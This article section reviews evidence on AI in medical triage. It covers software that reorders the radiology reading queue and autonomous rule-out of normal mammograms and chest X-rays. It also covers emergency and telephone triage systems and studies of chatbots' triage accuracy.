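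A long backlog weakens this protection, because the extra delay grows in proportion to the existing wait. With the flag rate in the worked example and a radiologist who is almost always busy, unflagged scans wait about 22 per cent longer. That is a few minutes in a short queue, but roughly ten hours in a two-day backlog. A hospital can limit the harm by moving up any scan that has waited beyond a set time, flagged or not. It should also measure how long unflagged emergencies wait, including those that no tool looks for. Before buying another product, a hospital can estimate these delays with Mastrianni and colleagues' simulation, which is in FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*.

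The other danger is that radiologists come to assume an unflagged scan is probably normal and read it less carefully. They would usually be right, since only 1 unflagged scan in 82 is urgent in the worked example. But if a radiologist overlooks the bleeding on that scan, the software's error becomes a missed diagnosis. Stroke teams run a similar risk if they stop looking for patients themselves and wait for phone alerts.

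## Reporting normal X-rays and mammograms without a radiologist

Some software reports the scans it rates as clearly normal, so radiologists read only the rest. This is usually called *rule-out*, and it could save a lot of work where most scans are normal. Vara, a Berlin company that makes such software, says about 97 per cent of mammograms in breast screening are normal. In most European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram.

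When software only reorders a queue, a radiologist still reads the scans it fails to flag, but under rule-out nobody reads a scan that the software clears by mistake. The patient hears that the scan was normal, and the disease goes undetected until it causes symptoms or shows up on a later scan. The LungIMPACT trial gives some idea of how long the delay can be. The median time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis was 177 days if both the AI and the radiologist had judged the X-ray normal, and 38 days if both had judged it abnormal, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. X-rays reveal only about four in five lung cancers, so better reading could not have prevented all of that delay.

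Nobody checks IDx-DR's negative results either, but many of its patients would otherwise have had no eye examination that year. A rule-out system, however, replaces a reading the patient would have had, so it has to be about as safe as that reading or save radiologists enough time to make up for the difference.

### Choosing a confidence threshold

Rule-out software typically gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for scans that look more suspicious. The maker or the hospital chooses a threshold, and the software clears every scan that scores below it. Raising the threshold clears more scans, including more from patients who have disease.

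In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (2025), Hovda, Larsen and colleagues measured this trade-off by running Vara's software on mammograms from just over a million past examinations in Norway's national screening programme. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers in those examinations. The table shows how many of these cancers the software would have cleared at four thresholds. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

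| Share of examinations cleared | Cancers cleared | Further examinations cleared for each further cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 1,100 |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 460 |

Automating the first half of the work misses few cancers, but each further step misses more. Raising the automated share from 80 to 90 per cent would have spared radiologists about 100,000 examinations over the whole period, but 223 more cancers would have been missed. A person has to choose the share to automate, because the choice depends on how many missed cancers the reduced workload is worth.

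Another 1,812 women in the Norwegian data had an *interval cancer*, one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. With the 70 per cent threshold, the software would have cleared 625 of these, but radiologists had missed them too, so rule-out would not have made those cases worse. The programme found 76.7 per cent of both kinds of cancer combined, and would still have found just over 75 per cent if nobody had read the 70 per cent of examinations with the lowest scores. However, some of the 107 lost cancers were not hard to see, since both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion in 12 of them.

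Radiologists found cancer in only 6 of every 1,000 Norwegian examinations, so even a program that reported every one as normal would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives a similar example from an emergency department. When the AI found no pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), it was right 99.7 per cent of the time, but it detected only three of the four cases. A hospital therefore needs to know what share of cases the software misses, as well as how often its normal reports are right.

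### Chest X-rays in Denmark

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the first European certificate for reporting normal chest X-rays autonomously. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested it on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals in the Copenhagen area. Three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal, and the researchers checked the software's results against those decisions.

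ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent. It also flagged 616 of the 617 with a critical finding. The one it missed showed a faint sign of pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which is 28 per cent of the normal ones but only 7.8 per cent of all the X-rays.

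The software cleared 130 X-rays as normal, but 10 of them were abnormal, so about 1 in 13 of its normal reports was wrong despite a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent. The error rate was this high because 72 per cent of the X-rays were abnormal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1 to 20 per cent for the share of chest X-rays that show disease. Even at 20 per cent, with the same sensitivity and specificity, fewer than 1 in 100 normal reports would be wrong. Rule-out therefore suits a clinic that mostly sees healthy people much better than it suits a hospital ward.

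The hospitals' own reports did worse than the software, mentioning an abnormality in only 72.3 per cent of the abnormal X-rays. That comparison overstates ChestLink's advantage. ChestLink flagged more than 90 per cent of all the X-rays, so it was unlikely to miss many abnormal ones, and a radiologist may deliberately leave a harmless old scar out of a report. The figures for critical findings are more persuasive, because a radiologist has no reason to omit those. The reports missed 39 of 597, and the software missed 1 of 617.

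*AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a later study that Plesner also led. The study covered 1,961 patients and used a commercial tool outside its approved purpose. The tool rates 85 possible findings. Its maker put the ratings on a common scale and took the highest as the overall score, so an X-ray counted as normal only if all 85 were low. At thresholds with a sensitivity of at least 98 per cent, the tool cleared between 24.5 and 52.7 per cent of the unremarkable X-rays.

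The software missed critical findings less often than the hospitals' reports did, but its mistakes were more serious on average. Both would be true if, for example, radiologists made 100 mistakes, 10 of them critical, and the software made 20, 5 of them critical. The software would miss half as many critical findings, but a quarter of its mistakes would be critical, compared with a tenth of theirs. In one real case, a 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist reported it and sent her for a CT scan. The software cleared the X-ray when the researchers set its sensitivity to 98 per cent, but not at 99 per cent.

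Plesner's explanation is that radiologists consider the patient's situation when they read an X-ray and the software does not. He concludes that software that reports X-rays on its own must be more sensitive than a radiologist to keep care at the same standard. This seems right, and it means that matching the radiologists' overall error rate is too low a target.

### Chest X-rays in Britain

Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, studied a product called red dot using 4,654 X-rays requested by general practitioners at two English hospital trusts over six weeks in spring 2023. The researchers had set a separate threshold for each trust, using about 1,000 of its earlier X-rays, because the software's scores can vary with a hospital's patients and equipment. For the analysis, they adjusted the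 thresholds so that the software cleared 20 per cent of the X-rays at each trust.

The software cleared 930 X-rays, and radiologists found something abnormal in 36 of them. The paper gives the error rate as 0.77 per cent, which is 36 out of all 4,654 X-rays, but the relevant figure for a patient who receives a normal report is 36 out of 930, or 3.9 per cent. The auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 clinically significant. Ten were long-standing bone abnormalities, and nine were poor images, such as those with the edge of a lung cut off.

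Finding no serious misses in 930 X-rays is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300. Every author also worked for the software's maker. Radiologists checked each cleared X-ray, nearly always within a day, even though the paper calls the reporting autonomous. If they had found a serious miss, the hospital could have called the patient back before much harm was done.

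A much larger study gives a better estimate. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (2026), Storey, Chung and colleagues ran another product on 63,083 X-rays from five NHS hospital sites over a year. This was a silent trial, meaning the software had no effect on patients' care. It cleared 12,422 X-rays. A language program sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal, and experts reviewed the cases where the report and the software disagreed. After setting aside 412 reports that the language program had mislabelled, they found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly abnormalities that were faint or partly hidden by other structures.

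Storey and colleagues put the rate of significant misses at 0.05 per cent, again as a share of all X-rays. Among the cleared X-rays it is 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400. Even if their software had the same rate, Smith and colleagues could easily have seen no significant misses in 930 X-rays.

The next table compares the studies. It includes a conference presentation on ChestLink in the UK, which AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* summarises.

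| Study | X-rays | Cleared | Abnormal, as a share of those cleared | Serious misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Denmark | 1,529 | 130 (9%) | 7.7% | 1 |
| Smith and colleagues, England | 4,654 | 930 (20%) | 3.9% | 0 |
| ChestLink, UK | 82,761 | about 10,000 (12%) | 4.3% | 15 |
| Storey and colleagues, UK | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 6%, before correcting mislabelled reports | 31 |

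The researchers did not all define a serious miss the same way, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. The two large studies used ordinary radiologists' reports as the standard, so they did not count tumours that both the software and the radiologist missed.

Smith and colleagues report that the NHS took 7.9 million chest X-rays in the year to April 2022. At the rate in the silent trial, using the software on all of them would lead to almost 4,000 significant misses a year that a radiologist would have caught. But Britain is short of radiologists, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. If radiologists didn't have to read the X-rays the software cleared, they could read the rest sooner and with more care, which would prevent some harm. None of these studies measured how much, because radiologists still read the cleared X-rays.

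Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that UK radiation rules require a person to sign off each report, so reporting by AI alone is hypothetical there for now. They also warn that radiologists who see only difficult scans may tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees need normal scans to learn from.

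### What "normal" has to cover

A negative result from IDx-DR concerns one disease, which experts grade on a written scale. A normal chest X-ray report covers everything in the image, including the lungs, heart and bones. The developers of red dot trained it on 45 kinds of abnormality, some so rare that a study of 1,500 patients might include one case or none. High overall sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that the software detects a particular rare abnormality.

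Experts also disagree about what counts as normal. Smith and colleagues counted mild curvature of the spine as normal in patients over 35 but not in younger ones. When they switched to a definition closer to the one the hospitals' doctors used, which ignores harmless findings such as old rib fractures, the number of errors fell from 36 to 22 with the same software and X-rays. Plesner's first study required a normal X-ray to have no abnormalities, while the second accepted certain minor findings. Nash and colleagues say there is no consensus on the definition, and they want professional bodies or regulators to settle on one before hospitals use such software.

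Until someone defines "normal", reporting normal chest X-rays is not a closed task, because its standard of correctness is not fixed. Even a single definition may not be enough. Findings that are normal for an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease would be worrying in a healthy 20-year-old, and some changes are expected after surgery. Nash and colleagues also mention a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request form can recommend one, but Red dot analyses only the image.

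In *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Carey reports a debate on this at the RSNA's 2025 meeting. The radiologist Saurabh Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist verifies. Warren Gefter replied that current AI is not accurate or comprehensive enough to read chest X-rays entirely on its own, though he accepted that it does well at narrow tasks, including identifying normal X-rays.

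Jha's comparison works only for a narrower task. A blood count is one number, and a laboratory can test its machine with a sample whose count it already knows. For X-rays taken at the bedside, Jha proposed that AI should report just three things: the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax. A hospital could test those three outputs thoroughly, but they would not amount to a report that the X-ray is normal.

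Breast screening is closer to a closed task. The women have no symptoms, and the programme takes a standard set of images to look for one disease. A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer, and following women until their next screening reveals many of the cancers the programme missed.

### Vara's certificate and its monitoring system

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced European certification for what it calls autonomous triage. The software may report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it, but at least one radiologist must read every mammogram it does not report as normal. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certificate covers only organised screening programmes, so a hospital may not use this mode for a woman who has found a lump.

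Vara attributes the certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets each site's threshold, then tracks changes in the mammography equipment, whether the software is running properly and daily signs of its performance. It also tracks how many cancers the site finds and how many women it *recalls*, or invites back for further tests. If any of these figures moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara presents this as the human oversight that EU law will require, though The Next Web notes that the requirement does not apply to such devices until August 2028.

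Returning to human reading is a sensible response to a fault because it can begin before anyone has found the cause. It helps only if the fault is detected soon enough, which depends on the kind of fault. If a new X-ray machine causes the software to give healthy breasts lower suspicion scores, the share of examinations the software clears will rise within days. A slow loss of accuracy is much harder to detect from the number of cancers found.

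In PRAIM, the large German study of Vara's software, each site averaged about 1,900 women screened and 12 cancers found a month. The number of cancers will often be three or four higher or lower by chance. If a site began to miss one in ten of the cancers it used to find, its monthly average would fall from 12 to about 11, and by a rough calculation it would take nearly three years for the drop to stand out clearly from chance. Combining figures from many sites would reveal a general fault much sooner, but could hide one that affects a single site.

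A falling detection rate also doesn't identify the women whose cancers the software cleared. So when ATMON returns a site to human reading, radiologists should review the mammograms the software recently cleared there. Vara's announcement doesn't mention this step or give the limits that trigger the alarm.

No screening programme was using autonomous triage when the certificate came out. Vara said programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow". Each country's screening guidelines would have to allow it first.

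### What PRAIM tested

Vara describes PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for its certificate, but radiologists in that study read every mammogram. PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), compared 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read using Vara's software with 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use it. The software labelled the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist dismissed an examination it had rated highly suspicious, it displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area.

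Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. Vara paid for the study, according to MedTech Dive. A more serious weakness is that radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. Some used it to read examinations labelled normal, then switched to another program for the harder ones. The researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this. Before the correction, recalls were more common with the software (44.5 per 1,000 women, against 38.4), so the result depends heavily on the correction being right.

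PRAIM contains useful evidence about rule-out, because the software scored the mammograms in both groups. It labelled 262,055 mammograms normal. Radiologists still recalled 3,067 of the women whose mammograms had this label, and found 45 cancers. If nobody had read these mammograms, the programme would have missed 45 of its 2,881 cancers, and about 3,000 women would have avoided a recall that found nothing.

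Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if radiologists had skipped every examination the software labelled normal. They would have had 56.7 per cent fewer to read, and the group with the software would still have had a detection rate 16.7 per cent higher than the other group's, because the software's warnings had led radiologists to 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed. That is a good argument for using the software, but the gain comes from the warnings, and a programme could use those and still have somebody read the normal examinations.

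The true number of cancers among the examinations labelled normal is probably higher than 45. When neither radiologist used the software, they found a cancer in 1 of every 4,300 such examinations, compared with 1 of every 7,700 when at least one did. The difference could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose examinations. But those using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination labelled normal and 30 seconds on one with no label, so some may have looked less carefully and missed cancers. The paper also has no interval cancer figures, which take two to three years to collect.

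### MASAI and the Córdoba trial

Sweden's MASAI trial randomised its participants and does have figures on interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

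| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44 per cent fall in radiologists' reading work. AusDoc's headline overstates the result, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in interval cancers runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening, and it did. It also found a statistically significant gain in sensitivity.

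The MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI can replace the second radiologist for most mammograms. It did not test replacing the first, because a radiologist read every mammogram and could still catch a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk. Vara's autonomous mode removes that safeguard, because no radiologist reads the mammograms it classifies as normal.

The closest test of that mode was a trial of a rival product, Transpara, in Córdoba, Spain. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the researchers assessed 31,301 women's mammograms, each in two ways. One was standard reading by two radiologists. In the other, the AI's low-risk verdict was final, and two radiologists with AI support read only the rest. The second method cut the reading work by 63.6 per cent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also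 raised recalls from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected.

Every mammogram also had a standard reading, so the researchers could count the cancers that the AI method missed. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by Transpara's maker, reports 11. In ten of those cases, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer, so most were probably hard to see. The standard readings protected the women in the trial, but they also mean nobody has yet observed what happens when a programme leaves mammograms unread by radiologists. The researchers say programmes would first need automatic checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

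*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review published in September 2026, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. It covers studies only up to 2025, so it includes neither the Córdoba results nor MASAI's figures on interval cancers. Those results strengthen the case for rule-out, particularly at a cautious threshold. A programme adopting rule-out could start by leaving only the lowest-scoring half of its mammograms unread by radiologists, and follow those women for interval cancers before raising the threshold. The Norwegian data suggest that very few cancers would be missed in that half.

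### The United States

As of late 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any software to report chest X-rays or mammograms as normal without a radiologist. ScreenPoint Medical said in March that the FDA had not cleared Transpara for autonomous use or rule-out. Vara called its certificate the first of its kind in the world for breast screening.

The FDA's recent decisions on chest X-ray software concern products that help a radiologist. In September it cleared a DeepHealth product that detects and locates suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). It has also given a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts preliminary reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation gives a maker closer contact with the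 agency and faster review, but does not authorize it to sell the product.

In 2020 the RSNA and the American College of Radiology asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal examinations, as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They objected partly because nobody had research-based criteria for showing that such software would work equally well at different hospitals. Vara's plan to set thresholds and monitor performance at each site is a reasonable answer to that objection, but nobody has yet tried it on mammograms that no radiologist reads.

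## Sorting patients by urgency in emergency departments, by telephone and by chatbot

*Clinical triage* means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should go. It differs from reordering scans with software, which the software's makers often also call triage. A CT scan arrives in a standard format, and a radiologist will eventually read it. Clinical triage relies on whatever a patient says or shows, which may leave out the most important fact, and it can result in the patient waiting for hours or staying at home.

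*Under-triage* means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and it can delay treatment that would have saved their life. *Over-triage* means rating a patient as more urgent than they are. Over-triage does that patient little harm, but in a full department it makes somebody else wait longer.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Most US emergency departments now sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which the American emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. A nurse works through the four questions in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) to give each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

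| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| A. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately? | If yes, level 1 |
| B. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or lethargic, or in severe pain or distress? | If yes, level 2 |
| C. How many kinds of resource, such as laboratory tests or scans, will the patient need? | Two or more, level 3; one, level 4; none, level 5 |
| D. Are the vital signs outside the normal limits? | If yes, reconsider the level |

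Parts of this are as mechanical as checking a roster. An adult meets the criteria in question D with a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92 per cent. In question C, two different blood tests count as one resource, but a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two.

But the nurse has to count resources by predicting what a doctor will order, before any doctor has seen the patient. Question B relies even more on judgement. The handbook gives examples of high-risk patients, such as someone on chemotherapy who has a fever, but no complete list. A pain score of 7 out of 10 only requires the nurse to consider level 2. Someone with an injured limb who reports 10 out of 10 can usually wait with ice and painkillers, but someone in severe pain from a kidney stone should not wait. Research cited in the handbook found that nurses' accuracy on question B was about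 43 per cent.

When a patient's vital signs cross the handbook's numerical limits, the nurse looks again and decides whether to change the level. In one of the handbook's examples, a 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain and vomiting has a pulse of 102, which is over the limit, but she stays at level 3 because her other signs are normal. In another, a 72-year-old woman with chronic lung disease and an infected cat bite has a pulse of 105, fast breathing and low oxygen. Her lung disease could explain all of that, but she moves up to level 2 because the infection may have spread and the steroids she takes can hide the signs.

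Nurses also respond to pressures they are supposed to ignore under the triage rules. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, nurses in crowded departments have tended to choose an urgency level that fits the number of free beds. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* (2026), based on observation and interviews in three Danish emergency departments, likewise describes triage as something staff negotiate rather than a standard act of classification.

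### How often nurses get it wrong

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest study of ESI, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, which covered 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. They judged each triage decision by what happened afterwards. For example, a level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if they went on to need a ventilator or certain critical drugs, and as over-triaged if they used fewer than two resources.

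Nurses under-triaged 3.3 per cent of patients and over-triaged 28.9 per cent. The under-triage rate is low partly because few visitors are critically ill. Nurses gave only 65.9 per cent of the critically ill patients a level of 1 or 2. They put some patients at level 4 who had strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs.

Specificity was 83.4 per cent. This figure and the share of patients at each level imply that about 31 in every 1,000 patients were critically ill. Nurses put 20 of them in the top two levels and the other 11 in lower levels. They also put about 161 patients who were not critically ill in the top two levels.

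Under-triage was three times as common at some hospitals as at others. Black patients had an 18.5 per cent higher risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for other differences.

This standard can blame nurses for under-triage when a patient got worse afterwards for reasons nobody could have foreseen. It can also miss errors because it depends on the treatment patients received. If the doctors missed an illness as well, the visit would not count as under-triaged. The figures also predate the 2023 revision of ESI, which the Emergency Nurses Association expects to help nurses identify level 2 patients.

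### NHS Pathways

A telephone service has to sort patients without seeing them. England's urgent-care line, NHS 111, and half of the country's ambulance services use a set of scripted questions called NHS Pathways. Trained advisers with no clinical qualification read out the questions. NHS Pathways has been in use since 2005 (NHS Digital, *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*) and handles over 15 million calls a year (Royal College of General Practitioners, *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*).

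NHS Digital's *How it works* describes the sequence. The adviser first asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and about conditions that callers often recognise themselves, such as a heart attack. If an answer is serious enough, an ambulance is sent and the questions stop. Otherwise the adviser uses a diagram to pick the part of the body with the main or worst symptom, and each answer determines the next question. The script ends in a "disposition", which states what kind of care the patient needs and how soon. Because the most dangerous possibilities come first, a long list of questions usually means a less serious problem. Clinicians have a further module for checking an adviser's assessment or taking over a complicated call.

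Unlike ESI, scripted telephone triage follows fixed rules once the answers are in. The same answers lead to the same disposition, and a program could check this for every call. The clinicians who wrote the script made the medical judgements in advance. The adviser has to turn what the caller says into one of the permitted answers, which can be hard. If a frightened man says his wife is "sort of breathing", the adviser, not the script, has to decide whether that means yes.

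The NHS also offers the same algorithm as a website, NHS 111 online, for people aged five and over. Patients choose from about 120 topics, answer the questions themselves, and act on the result before any clinician reviews it. England therefore already has an autonomous triage system that works by fixed rules.

### An older patient with vague fatigue

Suppose a 78-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after feeling tired and "not herself" for three days. She takes a beta blocker for her heart and a steroid for arthritis. Her pulse is 84, she takes 18 breaths a minute, and her temperature and oxygen level are normal.

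She needs no lifesaving intervention, so the nurse moves on to question B. Her tiredness may come from poor sleep, or it may be the only sign of a heart attack. According to the handbook, cardiac events can show up as fatigue, nausea or weakness, and nurses should be especially alert to this in women. New lethargy would put her at level 2, but the nurse has to decide whether her tiredness counts as lethargy. If it doesn't, she gets level 3, because blood tests and a heart tracing count as two resources. Her vital signs are normal, so question D doesn't change her level. But normal readings are less reassuring than usual here, because beta blockers hold the pulse down and steroids can weaken the body's response to infection.

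The written rules therefore permit either level. At level 3 she could wait a long time, because 61 per cent of the patients in the Californian study were at that level. A nurse might notice that she looks grey, or ask the daughter whether her mother got dressed this morning. A rule that put every tired older person at level 2 would remove the ambiguity, but it would fill the priority group with people who could safely wait.

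If she telephones, she has no single main symptom to report, and NHS Digital tells advisers to seek clinical advice in such cases. That is a sensible way to handle callers who don't fit the script. A general-purpose chatbot will usually just answer her, and the quality of the answer may depend on whether she mentions her tablets or the chatbot asks about them.

The handbook reports that people over 65 are at greater risk of under-triage, but Sax and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other illnesses and vital signs, patients aged 80 or over had a 34 per cent lower risk than those under 30. One possible explanation is that hospital records capture vague illness badly. The researchers say they could not measure confusion or distress well, and their method misses emergencies that nobody treated as emergencies.

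### AI support for triage nurses

A program could help with a patient like this by searching her records for risks that a hurried nurse might overlook. Some possible ones come from the Californian data, in which under-triage was 30 per cent more likely in patients taking insulin or a sulfonylurea (another drug that lowers blood sugar) and 37 per cent more likely in those who had recently been in intensive care.

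There is little evidence that such programs improve care. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) looked for studies from 2014 to 2024 that applied AI to emergency triage and reported its effect on workload, safety or accuracy. Only eight met its criteria.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports the most striking result since then. Nurses at one Istanbul hospital assessed 18,000 patients, a third with a program called Infermedica, a third with ESI and a third with the Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe. Infermedica takes the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, asks follow-up questions and recommends a level of urgency. The Infermedica group had 61 per cent lower odds of dying in the department than the Manchester group, and a complication rate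 of 4.4 per cent compared with 10.3 per cent.

These results are too good to take at face value. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in the odds of death runs from 53 to 68 per cent. By a rough calculation, an interval that narrow requires about 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in the two groups, yet the study excluded anyone with unstable vital signs. It is hard to see why so many stable patients would die in an emergency department within hours, or how better sorting would save most of them. Boğa accepts that the study could not firmly establish cause and effect. Nurses used all three systems, so the study also did not test triage without a nurse.

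A cautious hospital might let a program raise a patient's priority but never lower it, though this can also delay urgent care. Suppose that, among the 1,000 visitors described above, the program catches half of the 11 critically ill patients whom nurses miss but wrongly flags one in ten of the other people at levels 3 to 5. It would find five or six more emergencies, but it would also move up about 81 people who could have waited. The priority group would grow from 181 to about 267, so a critically ill patient whom the nurse had correctly identified might wait longer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how full the department is, and the hospital should work it out before switching the program on.

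### The test of ChatGPT Health

People can also ask a chatbot before they contact any health service. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). At the time, it ran on a small model called gpt-5-mini thinking. They wrote 60 cases and gave the chatbot 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

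The headline result was that the chatbot under-triaged patients in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52 per cent), but all 64 came from four cases covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one response, the chatbot recognised an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The chatbot under-triaged no patients in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis.

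Another failure is more worrying because a simple rule could have prevented it. One case described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results. Blood tests have no bearing on whether someone with suicidal thoughts should see a helpline number.

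### Results from other models

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same 60 cases to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original wording, 82 per cent of their answers were in the acceptable range, compared with 80 per cent of ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic versions.

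They then changed how the models received the question and how they had to answer. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases.

| Question and answer format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original wording, choice of four answers | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer in the model's own words | 50% |
| Patient-style message, choice of four answers | 21% |

The patient-style messages contained the same facts in both rows, so most of the rise to 50 per cent comes from the form of the answer. In every free-text answer counted as under-triage, the model told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no same-day option, so the judges, which were also language models, scored these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". Telling someone who is struggling to breathe to get care the same day is still worse than telling them to get it immediately, but much better than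 telling them to wait until tomorrow.

The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a lettered option, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats. A single under-triage rate is therefore weak evidence about a model unless researchers also report how the model had to answer.

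*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tests later models from OpenAI and Google on breathing problems. On high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are far below the earlier 52 per cent, but the cases were different, so the gap does not measure how much the models have improved. Companies have since released stronger models, which may make even fewer errors.

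### Why written cases can mislead

Written cases make triage easier because their writers have already picked out the relevant facts. Many cases in the ChatGPT Health test included laboratory results, which hardly anybody has at home. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem themselves. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to imagine and randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

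When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models chose the right level of care 56 per cent of the time. People using those models chose it less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better than people without them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

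All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing facts. But users will probably still omit some, so tests need real users. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, scores rose and poorly predicted the results with real participants.

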